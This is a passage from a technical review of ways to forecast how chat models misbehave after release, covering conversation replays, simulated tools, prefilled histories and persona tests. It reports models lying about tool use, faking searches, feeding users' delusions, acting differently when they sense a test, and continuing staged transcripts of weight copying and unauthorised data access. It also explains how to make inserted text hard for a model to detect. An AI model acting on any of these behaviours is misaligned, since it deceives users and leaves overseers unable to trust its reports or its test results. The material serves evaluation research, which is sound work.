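The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, drawn from four deployments (the versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 that reason before answering). It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. The deception categories are refined versions of those in earlier work by Williams, Raymond and Carroll from December 2025. The rates describe only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude business accounts, temporary chats and conversations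 with attached files.

A GPT-5 model graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison in step 5 can't reveal its grading mistakes. This matters when behaviours are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, about as many as the study measured in total for several behaviours. These false alarms would appear in both the forecast and the outcome, so the two would still agree.

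### Direction and rate

Developers particularly want to know which behaviours will become more common. OpenAI's usual test for this, called Challenging Prompts, uses real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons over the three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

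Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. The test drew no extremist replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 out of 10 right and Challenging Prompts gets 7. The simulation's correct predictions on extremism also rest on very few cases. For GPT-5.4, its estimate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, an increase of one reply in 200,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one in 200,000 as the lowest rate the method can be expected to measure.

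Almost any sensible forecast of exact rates will correlate with the outcome, because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

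The team had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat that assumption. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score, based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change that much.

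The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
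| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, the forecast implied that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

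Calculator hacking is also their only example of the audit in step 3 finding something new. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before release. But they ran that audit in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about the chance of catching a rarer one.

Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall has an advantage over forecasting the rate itself, because it compares two simulated rates and any bias common to both cancels. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for the old model to 25.1 for the new one, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates are too low, but the direction is right. Multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one makes the forecast worse about as often as it makes it better, across the nine behaviours with published figures.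 It does help for hate, where it gives 31, closer to the real 39.0 than the simulated 25.1.

### Unlike histories, unlike environment

A forecast can miss because users' conversations have changed or because the test differs from the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If $\tilde r(h)$ is the model's chance of the behaviour in the test environment, the total error is a product of two ratios:

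$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum D_{\text{old}}\,\tilde r}{\sum D_{\text{new}}\,\tilde r}}_{\text{histories}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sum D_{\text{new}}\,\tilde r}{\sum D_{\text{new}}\,r}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The first ratio compares GPT-5.4's replies to old and new histories in the same test environment. The second compares replayed and real replies for the same population of conversations, so it would be 1 if the test reproduced the product perfectly. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, they can partly cancel.

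The environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment accounts for a further factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since corrected. Tools also cause errors, because a web search run today may return different results from the user's search. It therefore makes sense that the forecast was worst for a behaviour involving the browser.

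Using more recent conversations might also reduce the history error. Behaviour rates often changed more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 measurements didn't begin until 12 March. But all four models belong to one family and serve similar uses, and users would ask a model with a major new ability for things that no old log contains.

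### What one reply per history leaves out

Sampling one reply from each of 200,000 histories is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but not to tell whether every history has a small chance of failure, as with model A, or a few histories cause a failure every time, as with model B.

A small second stage could show whether the failures are scattered across histories or caused by particular ones. At a rate of 35 per 100,000, the 200,000 histories yield about 70 bad replies. Generating 20 more replies from each of those 70 histories would add 1,400 replies, less than 1% of the original run. The share of new replies that are bad would be near zero if the failures were scattered and near one if particular histories caused them. Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates.

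Their rates are also per reply, while users experience whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 0.035% chance of showing the behaviour, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 1.7% chance of containing it at least once.

Simulating one turn leaves out everything the new model would have done earlier. The old model wrote the assistant's side of each history, and the new one might have steered the user elsewhere by then. The replay can show how a new model answers someone who already believes they have made a world-changing discovery, but not how many people it would lead to that belief. (Whether a model treats such borrowed turns as its own is a separate problem.)

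In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The breakdown of the errors also suggests that the benefit is limited. GPT-5.4's real conversations contain its own earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so the effect of leaving these out is part of the history error, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. The effect could be larger for two models that differ more than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do.

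### Simulating tools

A model working as an agent may edit files and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

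A GPT-5.4 model then tried to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence of realism by GPT-5.4's judgment, but GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and a different model might detect flaws that it misses. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave more direct evidence, with rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real sessions.

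### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could substitute for those logs. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

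Forecasts made by replaying about 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The forecasts are useful for distinguishing common failures from rare ones, but they are weak evidence of whether a new model is an improvement.

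The age and brevity of WildChat's conversations both affect the forecasts. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks than for the others. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on the deception categories from 2.5 to 3.1. Chance could explain that difference, though forecasts for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

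Outsiders, however, can give the same real histories to models from different companies, which the companies can't easily do with private logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag replies it judged misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented, extreme scenarios, while WildChat is full of ordinary requests. Both rankings may reflect the models' general quality, which would also explain why newer models tended to do better on each. An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was another OpenAI model.

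Checking a forecast from WildChat requires real traffic, so the company that holds the traffic has to do it. The factor of 2.44 comes from OpenAI's models and may not apply to another company's users.

### Histories from people who reported harm

A developer may want to know how a model treats users who are losing touch with reality, but a random sample of users would include few of them. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 histories of up to about 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for example by feeding delusions. At each user message, the model under test received the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply. The new replies were not added to the transcript, so they never affected later turns. GPT-5.1 graded the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing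 romantic attachment.

Eight members of the team chose the histories by checking that the original chatbot had shown one of these behaviours. The 589 histories therefore represent bad stretches in 18 people's conversations, not those people's ordinary conversations or chatbot users in general. Each participant contributed between 3 and 99 histories, but leaving out any one person did not reverse the main comparisons between models.

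The selection visibly affects the results. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it behaved much better when the team reran it on the same histories.

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational (such as romantic attachment) | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
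| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original replies were selected because they were bad, so a new reply sampled from the same history will often be better, as happened with the failed conversations in Turn Surgery. Moore and colleagues add that the real product had standing instructions, memory of past chats and perhaps a different version of the model, none of which the replay reproduces. One rerun per history isn't enough to tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference between the original and new replies.

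The rerun is the fairer baseline for a new model because it tests GPT-4o under the same conditions. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies was 71 points lower than the rate in the transcripts, but 35 points lower than the rate in the rerun. Every model in the study did better than the transcripts on this measure, but three did worse than the rerun of GPT-4o: a version of Grok 4.20 (70%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (64%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56%).

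Twenty messages may also be too few. When the team added 350 earlier messages before the history, the rate of failing to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The main results probably understate how badly models behave in the very long conversations these people were having.

### Reading the replies that users received

After release, a developer can skip the replay and grade what the model actually said, which removes the environment error. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* with 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. They looked for users at risk of suicide or self-harm who had not been offered help such as a crisis line.

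A language model flagged 800 conversations as possibly risky. The product's safety classifier had already caught 456 of them, and clinicians read the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and in 77 of those Ash had offered crisis resources without the classifier's help. The paper reports the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations. They are 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, which is closer to what someone at risk would want to know.

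The clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the same 20,000, without knowing how the model had graded them. Six involved a real risk, and Ash had offered help in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that failures affect at most 0.5% of conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash offered no help in about half of those. A random sample represents users well, but this one has too few conversations involving risk to rule that out.

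### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replayed real conversations also don't look like tests. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, can distort the results by behaving differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as real use or evaluations. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. Many of the conventional tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

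The team also checked how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of tests designed to detect scheming.

These results apply to GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. OpenAI makes its forecasts by having a new model continue an old one's conversations, and the new model might recognize the test from the unfamiliar style of the earlier replies. It might also notice that personal details have been removed. Moore and colleagues replaced users' names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

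Counting mentions of a test also misses any awareness of being tested that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Reading that reasoning may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

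A separate question is how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of a test. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

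Knowing that it is being evaluated doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it would handle well in practice.

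Real users' conversations would allow a cleaner version of this experiment. A researcher could replay a conversation, add a sign that it is a test, and compare branches with and without the sign. The difference would measure how awareness of being tested changes the model's responses across ordinary conversations, which a set of obvious tests can't measure.

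## Writing or prefilling a history the model did not produce

Few real conversations show an AI agent halfway through sabotaging its employer's research, and outsiders can't search private logs for them. So evaluators who want to know what a model would do next usually write the conversation themselves and present the assistant's turns to the model as its own.

Writing a history also takes far less computing than sampling conversations until the situation arises. If it arises by the fifth exchange in one conversation out of 1,000, a researcher needs about 50,000 conversations, or 250,000 assistant turns, to collect 50 examples. With 50 written histories, the researcher needs only 50 turns. Written histories also give every model the same input. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) fixed the assistant's earlier turns so that their scores would depend on each model's last reply,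 not on how its earlier conversation had gone.

The text placed under the assistant's name, called a prefill, can take several forms.

| What the researcher supplies | Example |
|---|---|
| A whole dialogue | An invented transcript of an agent copying its own weights to an outside server |
| Another model's transcript | Old ChatGPT traffic, replayed with a new model |
| One earlier reply | An answer that prefers coffee to tea, followed by a request for a final choice |
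| The start of the current reply | "I prefer coffee because I", which the model has to continue |

### The off-policy gap

A history is on-policy if the model under test wrote the assistant's turns in that conversation, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else. Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the population of histories that the model produces with its users, and $D_{\text{off}}$ the population that the researcher supplies. With $r(h)$ as the chance of the behaviour after history $h$, the off-policy gap is

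$$\Gamma = \sum_h D_{\text{off}}(h)\, r(h) - \sum_h D_{\text{on}}(h)\, r(h)$$

A model responds only to the text it receives, so the same $r(h)$ appears in both sums, and the gap comes entirely from differences between the two sets of histories.

In the café example, a researcher who writes the congratulations into every history will measure an endorsement rate of 80%, which is 28 points above the true overall rate of 52%. If a newer model endorses the resignation just as often after each opening (80% after congratulations, 10% after the question about savings) but congratulates the user only 5% of the time, its overall rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%. It would still score 80% on the written histories, because they replace its own first reply, which is where it improved.

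The 80% figure is right if the researcher only wants to know what happens once the model has congratulated someone. Even then, the written congratulations must resemble the model's own. If they are much warmer, the model may endorse the resignation more often than it would after its own.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, proves a limit on a closely related gap, between the average harm in a fixed set of replies and in the replies a model generates itself. Razeghi argues that principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" don't settle what to do when they conflict. Whether a model then asks a question, refuses or answers shows up only in the replies it generates. The same mathematics applies to histories:

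$$|\Gamma| \le \mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{off}}, D_{\text{on}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h \big|D_{\text{off}}(h) - D_{\text{on}}(h)\big|$$

The right-hand side, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two populations are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. (Razeghi's limit is twice as large, but only a harm score that can be negative needs the extra factor of 2.)

This distance also measures how easily a classifier could tell the two kinds of history apart. If half of a set of histories are written and half are the model's own, and the best possible classifier labels them correctly with probability $b$, the distance is $2b-1$. A classifier that is right 90% of the time therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.8. For long histories the distance will usually be close to 1, because two authors almost never produce the same several hundred words, and a distance near 1 allows a gap of any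 size. The gap can still be small, so it has to be measured by experiment. For example, if the written histories differed from the model's own only in their use of commas, a classifier could sort them perfectly even though the model behaved the same after both.

### How much the borrowed turns matter

Experiments from 2023 showed that harmless earlier turns can shift a model's answers. Researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 write 16 texts, made up of poems, stories, satires and opinion pieces, and placed each one before questions about values and personality. Stories made one older model less likely to endorse an ethics of duty, while all four kinds of writing made GPT-3.5 more likely to endorse it. Every model received the same 16 texts, so most of the five models were continuing from text that another model had written.

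Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, isolated the effect of the assistant's earlier turns. They took five real conversations of more than 20 exchanges with a chatbot playing a character. They kept the user's messages and every plot event, and rewrote the character's turns twice, once in specific, lively prose and once in generic, repetitive prose. Four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and a grader scored the replies from 1 to 5.

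| Model | After the better history | After the worse history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| All four | 4.64 | 4.30 | 0.33 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the better histories raised scores by 0.21 compared with the original conversations, and the worse ones lowered them by 0.13. However, the four models never continued the original histories. They were all compared with the same 100 reference replies, so both figures mix the effect of the history with differences between models. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above the reference even after the worse history. The difference of 0.33 between better and worse histories doesn't have this problem, because the same models wrote both sets of replies.

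Claude Sonnet 4.6 also went from scoring above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the better history to scoring below it after the worse one, but the second margin was 0.01, far too small to count as a real reversal. The gaps between models are more informative. The choice of history more than doubled DeepSeek's apparent disadvantage against GPT-5.1, from 0.37 points after the better history to 0.84 after the worse one.

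A grader who has just read a good conversation might rate the next reply more generously. To test this, Zhu and colleagues kept the replies and swapped the histories that the grader saw. When it saw the worse history, the grader still gave 4.50 to replies written after the better one and 4.30 to replies written after the worse one, even though the first group was at a disadvantage because it was written for a different history. The models therefore wrote better replies after better turns. Zhu and colleagues never added the new replies to the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would grow or fade over several exchanges.

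Graf and colleagues found almost no effect in a different kind of conversation. Their test asks up to seven related questions before a final question that stands on its own. GPT-4 wrote the answers to the earlier questions. When the team used answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the scores of the six models they tested changed by at most 2 percentage points. The models' ranking stayed the same on one of the two measures, and only the top two swapped places on the other. All six were variants of one small model, so other models might be more sensitive. The small effect makes sense because a model can answer a self-contained question without the earlier answers, whereas the next line of a story has to follow from the one before.

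### Detection and resistance

A model might also treat inserted text differently because it recognises that the text isn't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of this ability in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They avoided dramatic subjects at first, because a model that abandons a plan for world domination may be objecting to the plan without recognising that someone else wrote it.

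GPT-5 generated 3,000 questions about everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee, and the team removed duplicates to leave 1,527. They asked each model every question in seven different wordings and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these. The team then inserted text that argued for one of the two options, in one of three places:

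- the start of the model's reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence
- the first 25 words or so of its answer, also cut off
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asks for one final answer

Detection means the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance means its final choice goes against the inserted text. The table shows both measures for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual preference.

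| Inserted text | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted without detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never disowned text it had written, so even the 9% is evidence of some ability. In one conversation, it preferred a wildflower garden, and the team inserted a reply that praised manicured lawns. When asked for a final answer, Opus switched back to wildflowers and explained that its first answer "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It then claimed the inserted reply as its own.

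Across eight models, the three kinds of insertion and both directions of argument, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. This correlation compares average rates, so detection and resistance can still be linked within single conversations. When the team inserted reasoning, Opus both detected and resisted it in about 23% of cases, compared with about 17% expected if the two were unrelated.

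Resistance alone is poor evidence that a model has recognised an insertion. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the inserted text opposed the model's preference than when it matched. The definition nearly guarantees this, because a model can resist a matching text only by abandoning its own preference. A model that ignored the insertion would still count as resisting whenever the text opposed its preference, and only then.

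The team also tried 331 questions about ethics and goals such as gaining power. On these questions, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it objected openly, it called the question loaded or said it had overthought its earlier answer, and it almost never identified the inserted text as someone else's.

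The preference test also measures the off-policy gap directly. Opus chose the same option seven times out of seven without an insertion, but it went along with the inserted opposing reasoning about half the time. An evaluator who read only the conversations with insertions would badly misjudge what Opus usually prefers.

### What gives an insertion away

The Claude models detect inserted text mainly by its style. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash was no more likely to detect the rephrased text. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance. Some models missed even absurd changes of style. DeepSeek V3 detected none of the insertions that the team had rewritten in pirate dialect, while Opus detected 93%.

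Software can add clues that researchers don't see. Wang and colleagues saved conversations by several models and reloaded them with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, which added tags containing message identifiers to GPT-5.2's replies. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the model under test received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. In ordinary chats, Opus 4.5 disowned 34% of transcripts with the tags and 10% of those without. The tags made no clear difference in coding tasks, where there were only 47 transcripts per condition.

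Detection also depends heavily on how the researcher asks. On the preference questions, letting Opus reason before answering raised its accuracy on opposing reasoning from 72% to 96%. But on transcripts of coding tasks, a question that invited reasoning lowered its accuracy from 80% to 52%. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and listed signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style. A detection rate measured with such strong hints isn't comparable with one from a plain question.

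Models rarely mention tampering unless asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue 2,772 conversations each, most with one assistant turn replaced. For every model, fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the team replaced an assistant turn with a passage about the programming tool LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when simply told to continue, it carried on with the original subject and didn't mention the passage. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and other members of the same team, also found that the ability to detect tampering was inconsistent and rarely appeared unprompted. So when a model doesn't mention an insertion, an evaluator can't conclude that it went undetected.

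When asked to rate the chance of tampering, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an untouched one 80% of the time. GPT-4o did so 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Even the untouched turns came from public collections of conversations, so the experiment tests whether a model can detect a turn that doesn't fit, which is easier to compare across models but different from recognising its own writing.

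### The 88% figure for misaligned histories

In a test closer to the sabotage example, the same study used 500 invented transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying model weights or accessing data without permission. The researchers cut off each transcript late in the misconduct and had the model under test write the next message. Then they asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 said no in 88% of cases.

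This looks like strong detection, but nobody knows how often Opus would disown misconduct that it had really committed. If that share is $f$, its accuracy on an equal mix of invented and genuine transcripts is

$$\frac{0.88 + (1-f)}{2}$$

This is 94% if Opus always recognises its own misconduct, and 50% if it disowns its own misconduct as often as anyone else's. To measure $f$, the team would need transcripts in which Opus itself misbehaved this badly, and these are hard to get.

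A high value of $f$ is plausible because some models' claims of authorship depend on how well the work turned out. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful solutions than failed ones, whoever had written them. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the solutions, including most of its own successful ones. A model that denies having committed sabotage may be expressing disapproval, or predicting that it wouldn't do such a thing.

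Milder faults allow a partial control. Suppose a model sometimes claims to have run a software test that it skipped. A researcher could mix genuine examples of this with invented ones and ask the model the same question about both. If the model disowned both kinds equally often, its denials about sabotage would also be weak evidence that it had detected an invented history.

GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94% of transcripts, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Because the control is missing, this difference may mean either that newer models are better at stopping misconduct already under way or that they are better at recognising a staged history. If they are recognising the staging, the test would overstate how safely they behave after misconduct of their own.

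### Which services still accept inserted turns

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended writing the start of Claude's reply, for example to get a particular format. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support this, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for Agno, a tool for building agents. Agno now adds a user message to the end of any such request. This prevents errors in ordinary use, but it would spoil an experiment without warning, because the model would answer the added message instead of continuing the inserted text.

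Support varies widely elsewhere. Wang and colleagues gave three unfinished replies, including the one about coffee, to 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 continued all three properly. LiteLLM is a tool that passes requests to many providers. Its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* uses DeepSeek's chat model as an example that accepts a prefill, and describes a function that looks up whether a given model does. Trying a few unfinished sentences is more reliable because it tests what the service actually does. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines control the whole input, so they don't depend on a provider's rules.

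A service that refuses an unfinished reply may still accept complete earlier turns, as Opus 4.6 did in Wang's experiments. But editing a real conversation is harder with the newest Claude models, because Anthropic now checks that each block of the model's reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. The check applies to every programming account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to new accounts on several slightly older models. Anthropic introduced it to stop competitors from training models on Claude's outputs.

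A history written from scratch contains no such blocks, so it should pass the check. However, it also differs from a real history in lacking the model's earlier reasoning. Some borrowed transcripts lack it too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1, so the service leaves it out when a conversation moves between them. A fair comparison between written and genuine histories should leave the reasoning out of both.

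### Controls for a written history

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model advises the café owner after congratulating them on the plan. The researcher could separate most of the possible effects by comparing four versions of the conversation.

| Version | Assistant's first reply | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy control | The model's own congratulations | Behaviour with nothing inserted |
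| Reloaded copy | The same congratulations, sent through the insertion software | Effect of hidden tags and formatting |
| Agreeing insertion | Congratulations written by someone else | Effect of another author's wording |
| Opposing insertion | A warning written by someone else | Effect of a different position |

If the model replies differently to the on-policy control and the reloaded copy, the software is altering the history. The researcher should then read the raw request, because a transcript viewer may not show the change.

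The gap between the agreeing insertion and the on-policy control shows whether congratulations written for the model can stand in for its own. Suppose the model endorses the resignation after 45 of 50 different written replies (90%) and after 39 of 50 of its own replies (78%). The estimated gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 26, so the sample is too small to show whether the written replies are a good substitute.

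Matching the model's style makes an insertion much harder to detect. Wang and colleagues showed each model five of its own untouched answers and had it write the inserted text in the same style. For Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answer openings, and from 9% to 0% for earlier replies. Resistance fell less, and text in the model's style can still express a position the model would never take. A genuine reply is therefore still better if the researcher can get one by resampling, as Macar and colleagues did with single sentences of reasoning.

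The question about authorship should come after the reply being measured, because asking it earlier could change that reply. When the team warned Opus in advance that it might not have written some of its text, its resistance to opposing insertions rose by 17 to 45 points. In untouched conversations with a complete earlier reply, the warning also raised the share of final answers that went against that reply from 1% to 12%.

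Researchers should report detection and resistance separately, along with how often the model disowned its own text in the control. They should also keep the branches in which the model detected the insertion. Removing them would still leave unnatural behaviour in the sample, because Opus resisted 28% of the inserted earlier replies without detecting them.

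## Varying the simulated user and the assigned persona

The café examples so far have involved a single user. Many people would bring a model the same plan, some confident and others half hoping to be talked out of it, and the model might advise them differently. Researchers test this by having the simulated user play different people. In a separate kind of test, they assign a character to the model itself, for example by telling it to answer as a Buddhist monk, and see how its answers change. Papers call both the simulated users' descriptions and the model's assigned characters personas.

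In the trajectory formula, a user persona changes $q(u_t \mid c_{t-1})$, the probability of each user message. The model's instructions stay the same, so any change in its replies is a response to the person it appears to be talking to. An assigned persona changes $c_0$, the standing instructions, which are part of every history in the conversation. If a researcher tells a model to be disorganised and it describes a disorganised day, it has followed an instruction, so the reply is weak evidence of how the model behaves without an assigned persona.

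An assigned persona can still reveal a model's disposition if the researcher measures behavior that the persona's description doesn't ask for. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. At the start of a conversation, the models answered harmful requests more often with a persona than without one, and also refused more harmless requests, although playing a character requires neither change.

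### Crossing personas with topics

If confident users only ask about cafés and hesitant users only ask about moving abroad, a difference in the advice could come from the user or the topic. A crossed design separates the two effects by running every persona with every topic several times. The table gives invented rates at which a model endorses a risky plan.

| | Opening a café | Moving abroad without a job | Average |
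|---|---|---|---|
| Confident user | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Hesitant user | 32% | 36% | 34% |
| Average | 52% | 38% | 45% |

The main effect of the persona is the difference between the row averages, which is 22 percentage points. But confidence raises the endorsement rate by 40 points for the café and only 4 for the move, so the main effect describes neither topic well. When the effect of one factor depends on another, as the persona's effect depends on the topic here, the two factors interact. The size of this interaction is 40 − 4 = 36 points.

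With $i$ for the persona and $j$ for the topic, each rate in the table is

$$r_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the persona's and the topic's distances from it, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is what remains. For the confident café owner, the first three terms give 45 + 11 + 7 = 63%. The actual rate is 72%, so $\gamma$ is 9 points.

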